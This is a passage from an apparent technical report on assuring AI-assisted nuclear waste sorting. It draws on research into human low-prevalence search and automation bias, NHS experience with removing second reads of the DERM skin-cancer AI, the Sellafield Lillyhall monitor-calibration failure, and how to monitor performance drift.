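If 15 kinds appeared exactly once among 1,000 items, about 1.5% of the next items will be of kinds not seen in the trial. On a line that sorts 10,000 items a year, that is about three items a week at first. The trial's miss rate does not cover those items. The estimate assumes that the next items come from the same waste as the trial items, so it does not cover waste from a new vault.

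A buyer can separate two causes of poor performance by testing the machine at the factory and again on site, but only if both tests use the same items. Suppose the machine misses three of 300 dummy items at the factory and 15 of the same 300 on site. The extra misses must come from a change in the machine or its surroundings, such as transport damage, dust or different lighting. If the results match but the machine then does badly on vault waste, the dummies were probably too easy.

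### How people search for rare items

Many developers rely on people to catch what the AI component misses. This is harder when there is less to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. People who had found nothing for a long time gave up looking sooner, although the tools were no harder to see.

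Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) reproduced it with simulated X-ray images of luggage in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. They found that when targets were rare, people were less willing to report one but no worse at telling targets from other objects. In effect, people moved their own operating point, with more misses and fewer false alarms.

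That helps explain an apparent contradiction in medical research. In *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) varied the share of chest images with an abnormality from 28% down to 2%. They found no significant effect on how well readers could separate abnormal images from normal ones across all operating points. But that measure can stay the same while readers become more reluctant to report an abnormality, and on a sorting line that reluctance causes misses.

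Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known results, half of them showing cancer, to a clinic's normal workload. Cancer is rare in that workload, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same set on its own, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. There seems to be no comparable experiment on nuclear waste sorters, but it would be unwise to assume they are unaffected.

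### Checking a machine that is usually right

A person who reviews an AI component's work knows what the machine has decided. ONR warns that too much trust in AI can lead to errors, while too little reduces the benefits of automation. Experiments show how much error too much trust can cause.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, had volunteers carry out simulated flying tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and step in when the system missed a fault. The volunteers caught only 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when its reliability kept changing. The problem disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task. A waste sorter who also has to drive a crane, fill in records and answer the telephone is therefore a poor safeguard.

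People can also follow bad advice while looking at the evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

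The most worrying case on a sorting line is an ILW item that the AI component passes without flagging it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied the medical equivalent in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Their test set contained many cancers that the software had failed to mark. Readers who used the software found about a fifth of those cancers, whereas readers without it found nearly half. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured the readers who used the software. On a sorting line, the same effect would make the AI component and the reviewer more likely to miss the same item, just as a steel box can hide its contents from both a camera and a gamma detector.

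### What happens as the AI component improves

Suppose a reviewer looks at images of every item that the example line accepts as LLW. If the AI component misses 20% of ILW, about 1% of the items the reviewer sees are ILW (100 of 9,410). If the reviewer misses 30% of those, as the volunteers did at that prevalence, 30 ILW items are still accepted as LLW.

If developers reduced the AI component's miss rate to 1%, the reviewer would see only five ILW items among about 9,300, or roughly one in 1,900. Targets were far more common in the 2005 experiment, so we cannot infer the reviewer's miss rate from its results. If the reviewer missed 50% of the ILW items, two or three would get through, and the reviewer would have to look at more than 3,700 images for each one found.

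The whole line is still much safer than before. A better AI component increases misconsignments only if the reviewer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the component's falls. If the component's misses fall by half, for example, the reviewer's miss rate would have to double to cancel the gain.

The main danger is a safety case that treats reviewers' performance as fixed. Suppose an operator tests reviewers on a set of images in which half the items are ILW, finds that they miss 7% of the ILW, and applies that rate to the improved line. The operator would predict 0.35 misconsignments per 10,000 items, but the assumed miss rate of 50% gives 2.5, about seven times as many.

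The same problem arises for the radiographer who reviews images cleared by the weld-inspection tool in ONR's annex, because high manufacturing quality already makes defects scarce. If one weld in 100 had a serious defect and the tool found 90% of them, only about one cleared image in 1,000 would show one. Finding none in a few hundred cleared images would be little evidence of how well either the tool or the radiographer detects defects.

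People should do better when they check only doubtful items than when they check the whole accepted stream. In the earlier example, 40 of the 600 referred items, or nearly 7%, were ones the AI component had missed. A gamma detector can check the rest of the stream, and with a fixed alarm level it does not become less sensitive after a thousand clean items.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

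**Letting people correct themselves.** Fleck and Mitroff (2007, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*) let volunteers change their last answer. This removed much of the low-prevalence effect, because many misses happened when people pressed "no" too quickly and realised it a moment later. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*) tried it with luggage images, volunteers still missed many rare targets. A button to recall the last item costs little, but it may help less in waste sorting, because cluttered waste looks more like luggage than like a simple search picture.

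Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of making people more willing to report rare targets, and most failed. The one that worked was to interrupt the search with short sessions in which targets were common and the volunteers learned at once whether each answer was right. When targets became rare again, the volunteers kept a better balance between missed targets and false alarms. A sorting site could run such sessions with stored images at the start of a shift and after breaks, although nobody seems to have tested how long the benefit would last over months of nuclear work.

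Airports insert test images into screeners' normal work by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. This makes targets more common, gives screeners immediate feedback, and measures how many of the inserted weapons they find. It is much harder to establish whether it helps them find more real weapons, because real ones are so rare.

To raise the share of ILW from one in 1,900 to 10%, a sorting site would have to insert more than 1,000 ILW images among the 9,300 real ones. Going by the 2005 results, that might lower the reviewer's miss rate to about 16%. It would also add about 11% to the reviewer's workload and probably cause more false alarms. As with seeded items, reviewers must not be able to tell the inserted images from the real ones.

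**Showing people the machine's failures.** In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained volunteers to run a simulated process plant with an automatic adviser. Those who had experienced some of its failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The experiment had only 24 participants. Sites that keep images of the AI component's misses will have plenty of material for such training.

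A site could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI component's label. That should reduce the influence of wrong labels, but not the effect of rarity, because reviewers would still see hardly any ILW.

A site needs to keep its staff in practice, whatever remedy it chooses. ONR expects safety cases to consider how reliance on AI could affect staff skills in the long term. Skill loss matters especially if a reversal trigger restores manual sorting, because operators who have not sorted by hand for three years may have a higher miss rate than they did before the machine arrived.

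### How good is the manual process?

ONR's figure of zero misconsignments is a demanding standard for the AI component, but developers describe manual sorting less favourably. Innovative Physics' *AI-Powered Waste Intelligence* calls it "prone to errors" but gives no error count. *Demonstration of a prototype autonomous sort and segregation system*, which describes a 2021 robot that weighs objects and measures their radiation, says human operators are excessively cautious.

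Excessive caution could explain why the manual process recorded zero misses. If so, its miss rate is low because its false alarm rate is high, and a fair comparison with the AI component has to include both rates.

The record could also be clean because nobody found the errors. If people sorted the example line by hand, where 5% of items are ILW, the 2005 experiment suggests they would miss between 16% and 30% of the ILW items. At a miss rate of 20%, they would miss 100 of the 500 ILW items in every 10,000 items sorted. A gamma detector that caught 95% of those would leave five misconsignments. These figures are not estimates for any real site, where trained staff may do much better.

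If the site that receives the waste re-measures one item in 100, each misconsignment has a 1% chance of discovery. After 100,000 items there would be 50 misconsignments, and a 61% chance (0.99^50) that the records still showed none.

A small change adapts the 3/n rule to this case. If n items leave the site and each misconsignment has a probability d of discovery, a record of zero gives a 95% upper bound of roughly

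3 / (n × d).

With 100,000 items and a 1% chance of discovering each misconsignment, the upper bound on the misconsignment rate is 0.3%, or about 300 items. If every misconsignment were discovered, the bound would be three items. ONR gives neither the number of items nor the chance of discovery, so its count of zero misconsignments cannot establish that the rate is low.

The manual process therefore needs its own trial, with seeded ILW items and an independent assay of some of the accepted waste. A site could do much of this while it tests the machine. People and the AI component would classify the same items without seeing each other's answers, and the site would assay every item they disagreed on.

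Suppose the assays confirm 12 ILW items that only the people caught and eight that only the AI component caught. The component then missed four more ILW items than the people did, regardless of how many both missed. With only 20 such items, a split at least this uneven would happen about half the time even if the two were equally good, so this result would not show that the people were better. The site can use this method to answer ONR's question of whether the machine matches the present process, and it might take a few hundred assays instead of 10,000. To learn how many ILW items both missed, the site would still have to assay some of the items that both had accepted.

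## What has been observed when checks were reduced on systems in service

Some NHS hospitals in England put an AI system into service to sort skin lesions, had a specialist check the cases it cleared, counted what the specialist found, and then dropped the check. ONR suggests nuclear sites might do the same with waste. The hospitals' system, DERM, comes from the London company Skin Analytics and sorts images of moles and other marks that a family doctor has referred as possible cancer. A cancer that DERM labels benign is a miss, and the patients it clears for discharge correspond to the accepted LLW stream.

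A photographer or healthcare assistant takes the images with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then gives each lesion one of seven labels, ranging from melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, to benign. It picks the most dangerous label whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a harmless one is more likely. If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. A hospital dermatologist reviews the rest.

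### Birmingham and West Suffolk

Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, followed DERM at hospital trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022. Some of them worked for Skin Analytics. The trusts did not use DERM for children, lesions wider than 15 mm, or lesions under nails or hidden by hair, among other exclusions. They also had a second read, which DERM's certification did not require. Within 48 hours, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics looked at every case DERM had marked for discharge and could send it to the hospital instead.

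The trusts could discover a missed cancer in two ways. If the second reader overturned a discharge, the hospital might take a biopsy and find cancer. A discharged patient might also return with the same lesion, and the study counted a cancer found this way within six months as a miss.

Skin Analytics replaced the software with a new version in April 2022, so there are two sets of results.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
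|---|---|---|
| Cases DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 583 | 734 |
| Cancers found among the overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

With the earlier version, second readers found one cancer for every 130 cases they read. With the later version, they sent 734 people for hospital review, which found no cancers, although many of those people needed treatment or follow-up for something else. During the study, no patient who was discharged after being cleared by either version came back with cancer.

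The later version also referred all 248 confirmed cancers among the lesions with a known outcome, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 1.2%. For the 76 melanomas alone, the bound is 3.9%, which just meets the company's target of finding at least 95% of melanomas. West Suffolk's 18 melanomas alone would not have been enough to show this, because they give a bound of 15%.

Thomas and colleagues concluded that the second read could be dropped. They also proposed that other medical AI should keep a second read until the device has met its target for at least six months at two or more sites. The rule is sensible, but they published it alongside results that already satisfied it. It also compares the target with the observed rate instead of a bound on the true rate, so a site with few cancers can pass by luck. A version of the device that found only 90% of melanomas would have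 a 15% chance of finding all 18 in West Suffolk.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on the study, doubted the figure of zero. They pointed out that when the software changed, the share of referred patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software should not change how many patients have cancer. If the earlier shares had held, about 980 cancers would have been recorded in the later period instead of 518. They suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result. They also objected that the study gave no breakdown of the quarter of referrals that DERM never assessed.

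The published reply, *Response*, accepts part of the criticism about missing results but denies that it substantially undermines the findings. That denial seems right for the improvement between versions. At the earlier version's rate, the 734 overturned cases would have included about 15 cancers. Even if half of those were still undiagnosed, the chance of finding none of the others would be less than one in 1,000. But the missing results make it much harder to estimate how low the later version's miss rate was.

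### What the second read caught in Salford

In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026), NHS dermatologists Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues checked DERM's performance on the first 1,230 lesions it assessed at their department in the North West of England, beginning in November 2024. The trust had a person review every discharge DERM proposed.

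The reviewers looked at 311 cases in which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. They discharged 231 patients and sent 80 to a clinic, where 35 had biopsies. Four of the 35 had cancers that DERM had classified as benign. One was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do. The review therefore found one missed cancer for every 78 cases reviewed, or 1.3%, with an upper bound of 2.9%.

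Salford's four cancers among 311 cleared cases are hard to reconcile with the zero among 1,783 in Birmingham and West Suffolk. If cancers were equally common among cleared cases in both studies, the chance that all four would be in Salford would be about 1 in 2,000. Unfinished biopsies in the earlier study could explain the difference, as could different patients, photographs or software.

Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. Their trust had kept the review, so nobody knows what would have happened to the four patients without it. Some might have come back when their lesions changed.

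DERM also labelled three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a patch of sun damage that can become cancerous. It still referred those patients, so a dermatologist saw them. Earnshaw and colleagues point out that a hospital that gave this label low priority might take a long time to see such patients. Whether a wrong label does harm therefore depends on where the hospital sends patients with that label. Similarly, if a waste site later sent one of the AI component's categories to a different store, some labelling errors that had been harmless would become misconsignments.

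### Two years of results from 31 services

The largest set of figures comes from Skin Analytics itself. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed in 31 services between December 2023 and November 2025. Dermatologists gave every lesion a second read, so the figures measure how often the AI component was wrong while that check was still in place.

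DERM found 96.9% of melanomas (95% interval 96.1% to 97.6%). Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports that DERM found 98% of 9,742 skin cancers of all types, so it missed roughly 200. McLauchlan and colleagues also report that 99.5% of the lesions DERM cleared were free of cancer. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, repeats this as DERM ruling out skin cancer "99.5% of the time", which a patient could misread as a miss rate of one cancer in 200. The miss rate is about one in 50, or 2%, and the 0.5% is stream contamination, the share of cleared lesions that were cancerous.

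If Salford's contamination rate was also 0.5%, its reviewers should have found one or two cancers among 311 cases. The chance of finding four or more would be about 7%, so Salford's result may be due to chance.

The company had no final outcome for about 26,000 lesions, or 22.5% of the total. If 1% of those were cancers that DERM had cleared, the miss rate would be about 4.6% instead of 2%. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on the lesions without a final outcome. For lesions without a biopsy, the ground truth was only the opinion of a dermatologist, who could have made the same mistake as DERM.

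### Who allowed the second read to go

DERM has a European Class III certificate, the highest class for medical devices, which covers use without a clinician. A committee of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to adopt, at first recommended only more research on DERM. Objectors argued that NICE had not followed its own process, and a panel agreed, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*. In May 2025, NICE conditionally recommended DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, and it left that recommendation unchanged when it updated the guidance in March 2026.

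The committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but neither of the two studies it relied on tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent. In one study, DERM found 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from images found 97%. DERM therefore missed twice as many, but the study was so small that DERM's true figure could have been from about 85% to 98%. In the other study, DERM did slightly better than dermatologists who saw patients in person.

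In *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England says a hospital should consider starting with a second read and can stop it "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". For patients with black or brown skin, however, the hospital should keep the second read for the whole three years. NHS England does not say how many cases are needed to establish local confidence, what miss rate would be too high or what should lead a hospital to reinstate the second read.

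Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* takes "local confidence" to mean that staff can take good photographs and apply the exclusions correctly. On this view, the pooled national results have already established DERM's accuracy, and each hospital need only show that it uses DERM properly. This is reasonable because a single hospital would need years to collect enough melanomas to measure accuracy itself, but it assumes that the hospital's patients and photographs resemble those in the national results.

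The British Association of Dermatologists disagreed with dropping the check and recommended that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence (The Independent, *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, 2025).

Nobody in this debate seems to have published what human review costs per additional cancer caught, but the available figures allow a rough estimate. Of 10,000 urgent referrals, about 600 have cancer, and DERM can assess about three quarters of lesions, so it would see about 450 cancers. NICE cites an estimate that human review would raise detection from 95% to around 98%, so dropping the review would mean 13 or 14 more missed cancers. Skin Analytics says dropping it would also free about 900 dermatologist appointments and save about £60,000. That saving is roughly £4,400 for each additional missed cancer.

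If DERM finds 98% of cancers by itself, as the national figures suggest, and reviewers would catch the same share of its misses, the number of extra missed cancers falls to five or six and the saving rises to about £11,000 per extra missed cancer. The types of cancer missed matter as much as the number, because a basal cell carcinoma found a few months late may do little damage, whereas a melanoma found late can be fatal. The freed appointments also help other waiting patients, some of whom have cancer. A waste site that drops an assay saves money and perhaps reduces its staff's radiation dose, but it does not find other ILW sooner.

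### After the second read stopped

Results from the period without a second read are only beginning to appear. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports a conference presentation by Lucy Thomas, lead author on the Birmingham and West Suffolk study. Two hospital sites managed 8,391 patients on a pathway where DERM could discharge people with no clinician involved. DERM cleared 37% of cases at one site and 32% at the other, and after exclusions the sites discharged 31% and 25% this way. Thomas put the time saved at 2,851 clinician hours compared with seeing patients in person.

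HealthDay reports only that misses were "rare" and that the team identified no adverse outcomes in the follow-up available. It does not give the number of misses or the length of the follow-up. Between about 2,100 and 2,600 people left the pathway without a clinician looking at their images. If 0.5% of them had cancer, as in the national figures, the pathway would have missed between 10 and 13 cancers. Ten misses among 8,391 patients would also be rare, so we cannot tell from that word whether the service did better than expected, worse or about the same.

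Hospitals are expanding this kind of use anyway. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* describes a 75% cut in clinicians' processing time. According to Stanciuc, Skin Analytics announced in October 2026 that DERM would go live at all 18 trusts in the NHS's South East region, which has about nine million people. The company expects to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment.

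NHS England's published recommendations do not include random second reads once a hospital has moved to autonomous use. For most patients, removing the check therefore also removes the best way to count misses. Second reads continue only for people with black or brown skin, who are not a random sample of all patients.

A minimum check rate would add little work. Suppose a trust with 10,000 referrals a year discharges 3,000 people through DERM and has a dermatologist review a random tenth of them. If 0.5% of the people discharged had cancer, those 300 cases would include one or two cancers. The dermatologist might catch one, so the trust would learn little from a single year. Eighteen trusts of that size would together find about 16 a year, enough to notice if the rate doubled.

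### How often people miss the same things

To decide fairly whether to remove a human check, one also has to know the human miss rate. Stanciuc cites a 2024 comparison by Edge Health, a consultancy, in which 99.8% of the lesions that DERM cleared of melanoma were free of it, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. But Skin Analytics explains that the DERM figure came from its NHS services and the dermatologist figure from a review of published studies. The patients and the ground truth were therefore different, so the comparison is not direct, even with a similar rate of melanoma in both groups.

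The Salford study compared DERM and dermatologists on the same lesions. DERM identified 95.3% of the biopsied cancers as cancer, and dermatologists named cancer as their leading diagnosis in 88.5%. The dermatologists had ordered all of those biopsies, so even the cancers they had not named as their leading diagnosis were diagnosed. The study counted only biopsied lesions, so it cannot show how many cancers the dermatologists missed by not ordering a biopsy.

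*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes how two hospitals used software to look for findings that radiologists had missed. The software checked 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported and flagged possible disagreements with 5,289 of the reports. An outside radiologist reviewed these and kept 47 as possible misses. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those as important misses, mostly small growths in the lung.

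The radiologists' miss rate depends on what share of the X-rays were abnormal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for this share in published studies. If 1% were abnormal, the radiologists missed at least 14% of the abnormal X-rays. If 20% were abnormal, they missed at least 0.7%. These are minimums because nobody rechecked the X-rays on which the software and the radiologist agreed.

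This added a check on people, and neither hospital removed one. A waste site could test its manual sorting the same way, by assaying the items that its workers accept but the AI component flags. If the AI component flagged 21% of the accepted items, as the software did with X-rays, the example line would need about 2,000 assays.

### Why service records can look too good

Hospitals that introduce DERM do not usually keep a matched group of patients on the old pathway. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the two trusts lacked good pre-DERM figures for biopsies and several kinds of diagnosis. In the later conference results, between 26% and 29% of patients on the autonomous pathway had a biopsy, compared with 43% of those seen in person. The lower rate could mean that there were fewer unnecessary biopsies, that patients with more suspicious lesions were seen in person, or that DERM discharged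 people who should have had a biopsy. Only a trial that assigned similar patients to each pathway could distinguish between these explanations.

Misses also take time to appear. A discharged patient has to notice a change, see a doctor again and wait for a biopsy. If this takes eight months, a six-month limit leaves the cancer out of the miss count. If the patient has moved to another area, the first hospital may never learn of the cancer. When a patient comes back and is found to have cancer, it may not have been there at the first visit. Skin Analytics asks a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert to judge this from the old images, which is reasonable but leaves room for judgements that favour the company.

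Operators also tend to automate the easiest cases first. According to NICE, DERM cannot assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway. These include lesions on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, only 94 lesions from people with the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis, and one was a confirmed skin cancer by the study's main definition. DERM referred it correctly, but one case is too few to estimate how often DERM misses cancers in this group.

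Keeping the second read for this group was therefore a good decision. Skin Analytics estimates that it affects only 2% to 4% of patients, so the hospital keeps most of the saving. A nuclear site could likewise continue to assay every sealed source or closed box after reducing checks on common steel fittings.

### How waste differs from skin lesions

Auto-SAS has no comparable record because it has no checks in service to reduce yet. The differences between the two kinds of sorting affect how much its operators can borrow from the NHS.

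| | DERM in the NHS | A nuclear sorting line |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 9,742 confirmed cancers in two years, across 31 services | 500 ILW items a year on the example line |
| How a miss comes to light | The patient notices a change and returns | Someone measures the item again |
| Checking accepted items | Doctors cannot ethically biopsy every harmless-looking lesion | Operators can assay any item they choose |
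| Correcting a miss | Treatment may come too late | Retrieval is fairly easy before dispatch and very hard after grouting |

The example line would take almost 20 years to sort as many ILW items as DERM has assessed cancers. A single nuclear site cannot collect evidence on that scale, and there are no similar machines whose results it could pool. If Sellafield later buys the same machine as Oldbury, the two sites could share some evidence about the AI component, but each would still need to show that its waste, lighting and sensors were similar enough for the shared evidence to apply.

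NHS England expects hospitals to tell discharged patients to keep watching the lesion, so a missed cancer may still be found if the patient notices a change and returns. Nobody gets a similar warning about a missed ILW fitting, so a record with no reported misses is even weaker evidence at a waste site than at a hospital.

Nuclear operators have better ground truth, though, because they assay waste at random. An equivalent check would settle many of the arguments about DERM. Waiting for results is also safer with waste than with a melanoma, which can spread in the meantime, because a fitting does not become more radioactive in a holding area.

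The NHS also accepts a miss rate that would be far too high for ONR's sorting use case. An AI component that found 98% of ILW would still miss 10 of the example line's 500 ILW items. When a hospital drops the second read, no later check can catch a missed cancer before the patient is discharged. Likewise, a waste line that dropped its gamma detector because of a similar record would misconsign all 10 items.

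Second readers found 12 cancers with one version of DERM's software and none with the next, so sites using other systems also have good reason to restart their count after retraining. The new version happened to be better, but if it had been worse, an operator who had already removed the check would have had trouble noticing.

Skin Analytics' view that each hospital should practise with the second read in place also makes sense for waste sorting. Routine audits in Birmingham and West Suffolk found that staff had taken a small number of images with the wrong kind of lens, which national data on the AI component could not have revealed. On a sorting line, the equivalent might be a dirty camera window or a brighter replacement lamp, and the site would have to find it with its own checks.

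## Failures after a good start: case reports and changing performance

Some faults are harder to see than a dirty camera window. At Sellafield, a fault in two radiation monitors went unnoticed for about five months of full operation. The monitors used no AI, but they did much the same job as the gamma detector on the example line, and the courts recorded in detail what went wrong.

### The bags at Lillyhall

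In 2009 Sellafield Limited set up a route for waste that was probably not radioactive, such as mop heads and office equipment. This "exempt" waste can go to ordinary landfill. The Court of Appeal's *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014) describes how the route worked. Workers measured the surface of the waste with handheld monitors and wrote the results on a form. Each bag of waste then went through two machines. The first was meant to pick out radioactive bags, and the second was a final check on the rest.

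Each machine had two detector heads. One measured dose rates up to 20 microsieverts per hour and worked properly. The other measured stronger bags, up to 100 microsieverts per hour, and its software multiplied each measurement by a conversion factor. The manufacturer had delivered the machines with that factor set to zero, and nobody at Sellafield changed it. The machines therefore recorded any bag above 20 microsieverts per hour as zero and let it through, although they could still stop less radioactive bags.

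The route came into full operation in November 2009. On 12 April 2010 Sellafield sent the first 1,000 bags to the Lillyhall landfill in Workington. A week later, during a training exercise, staff put through a bag that gave off 41 microsieverts per hour, and the machines classed it as exempt. The operator then checked the detailed report that the second machine produced for each bag, which showed the true dose rate. Apparently the machine had been recording the correct dose rate in its reports but using an incorrect one to sort the bags.

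Of about 5,000 bags that had gone through, the reports identified five with dose rates between 23 and 32 microsieverts per hour. Four were at the landfill and one was still at Sellafield. ONR's *Sellafield Limited pleads guilty to nuclear regulators' charges* (2013) describes the four as mixed waste, such as plastic, paper and clothing, that should have gone to the low-level waste facility at Drigg. The Court of Appeal, however, classed three of them as low-level waste and one as intermediate-level waste. By the court's classification, intermediate-level waste had reached a landfill that could accept no more than 0.4 becquerels per gram.

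The bags almost certainly harmed nobody. Experts compared the dose from handling them with that from a flight to Paris, although handling such waste regularly for years would have slightly raised the risk of dying from cancer. Sellafield got the bags back, and monitoring found no contamination left at the landfill, according to ONR's *Sellafield fined after incorrect disposal of radioactive waste* (2013). In June 2013 Carlisle Crown Court fined the company £700,000, or £100,000 for each of seven offences, and ordered it to pay £72,635 in costs. The Court of Appeal found "the clearest negligence" and dismissed Sellafield's appeal against the fine.

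### Which checks would have found the fault

The prosecution listed six missed opportunities, and Sellafield did not dispute them. The company had ordered two final-check machines instead of one of each kind, so the manufacturer never calibrated the stronger head for its role in the first machine. Sellafield had no system to ensure that its own staff calibrated it. Nobody tested that head during the trials, compared the machines' results with the handheld readings, looked at the detailed reports or routinely checked the calibration. Two of these checks would have taken almost no effort, because the readings already existed.

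Some of the early-operation checks described in earlier sections would have worked much better than others.

| Check | Would it have found the fault? |
|---|---|
| One test bag above 20 microsieverts per hour | Yes, at the first attempt |
| Any number of test bags below 20 | No, because the other head measured those correctly |
| A second pass through either machine | No, because both had the same fault |
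| Comparison with the handheld readings | Very probably, once a strong bag had gone through |
| Independent measurement of a random 5% of accepted bags | Probably not |
| Holding bags before dispatch | No, unless someone measured them during the hold |

Random checks would probably have missed the fault because only five bags in 5,000, or 0.1%, were above the limit of the working head. A 5% sample had a 23% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.95^5). A single strong test bag would have revealed the fault, which affected every strong bag. But 300 weak test bags would all have given correct results, and an operator could have concluded that the miss rate was below 1%. Seeded items therefore need to cover the full range of each instrument, especially the top.

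Sellafield also held some bags far longer than the four weeks suggested earlier, since the first batch left five months after full operation began. It had plenty of time to find the fault before dispatch but ran no check that could have detected it. The BBC's *Sellafield fined for sending radioactive waste to wrong site* reports that a company spokesman later told reporters the plant had added safety checks.

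The important checks at Lillyhall were missing from the start, so the case does not show what happens when a site relaxes checks that have been working. A failure after a site had reduced its checks could easily leave less evidence. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that incident reports are unlikely to supply this evidence in hospitals, because people report few incidents involving medical devices.

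Staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, discovered a failure because they were still monitoring the system. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how they monitor 17 image-analysis algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count for one algorithm, which maps nerve pathways in brain scans, fell to zero. Someone had changed the description of a type of scan, so the software that selected scans by description no longer sent any to the algorithm, which was itself unchanged.

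On a sorting line, a renamed category could similarly cause some items to bypass the gamma detector. The detector's error rate would look normal, because it would include only the items measured. Comparing the number of items accepted each day with the number of detector readings would reveal the missing readings.

### Why performance changes

Drift is a change in performance caused by changes in the items, sensors or surroundings. It can happen even if the AI component stays the same. A new vault may hold more crushed fittings than the last one. Drift can be gradual, as when radiation darkens a camera lens, or sudden, as when a brighter replacement lamp changes every image.

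A worn motor in the robot's arm can also affect the gamma detector's readings. Suppose the arm used to hold each item 30 cm from the detector but now holds it 33 cm away. For a small item, the reading falls by about 17%, because radiation weakens with the square of the distance. An ILW item that used to just set off the alarm may now pass without doing so.

*Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a 2023 report by ONR and the Environment Agency on an earlier AI sandbox, lists ageing motors, lighting and temperature among the changes that can affect performance. Participants thought it would be difficult to train an AI system to recognise that its own camera or lighting had failed, so they recommended protection that does not use AI. The report also suggests that some tests normally done at the factory may have to be done on site, in the real surroundings.

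It recommends locking the model, so that it changes only when engineers deliberately change it under a controlled procedure. The participants thought a system that keeps learning in service was unlikely to be justifiable on safety grounds. Even with a locked model, the site still has to look for changes in the waste and the equipment.

### What researchers found when they tested again

Performance often falls over time, but the size of the drop varies widely. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found some degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will get worse. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration that produced more false positives over time, making its alarms less reliable.

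*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) shows that a single figure for the decline can mislead. The study retested sensor-based classifiers underground after nearly three years. In one version, precision (the share of a class's labels that are correct) had fallen from 0.656 to 0.187 when averaged over all 95 classes. But 53 of those classes no longer existed underground, and each counted as zero. Average precision for the remaining 42 was about 0.42, so the missing classes explain roughly half of the fall.

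Ignoring the missing classes would hide the fact that some versions still gave more than 40% of their labels to classes that no longer existed, because precision for the remaining classes does not count those errors. A sorting site could use such labels as a warning, since operators can count them without assaying any items. If the site's records show that a vault contains no fuel-element debris, any debris label from the AI component is probably wrong, unless the records are.

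A software update can also improve or worsen performance. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, trained models on ultrasound measurements of breast lumps and tested them on 385 women measured with both the old and the new scanner software. With the new software, the average first reading for the same lumps rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. The study scored the models by how often they would rank a malignant lump above a benign one. Two models' scores rose, from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934, while a third model's score fell from 0.894 to 0.847.

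An engineer could not have predicted those results from the change in readings alone. Even the improved models might need a new threshold, because a model can rank lumps better and still give all of them higher scores. The study was retrospective, so it shows how an update can affect a model but not how quickly a hospital would notice.

### Monitoring what goes into the AI component

The easiest monitoring compares new inputs with those from the trial. Software can track image brightness, item size, weight and the spread of the AI component's scores even when no one knows an item's true class. Cook and colleagues set alerts for scanner models that had not appeared before and for values outside the earlier range.

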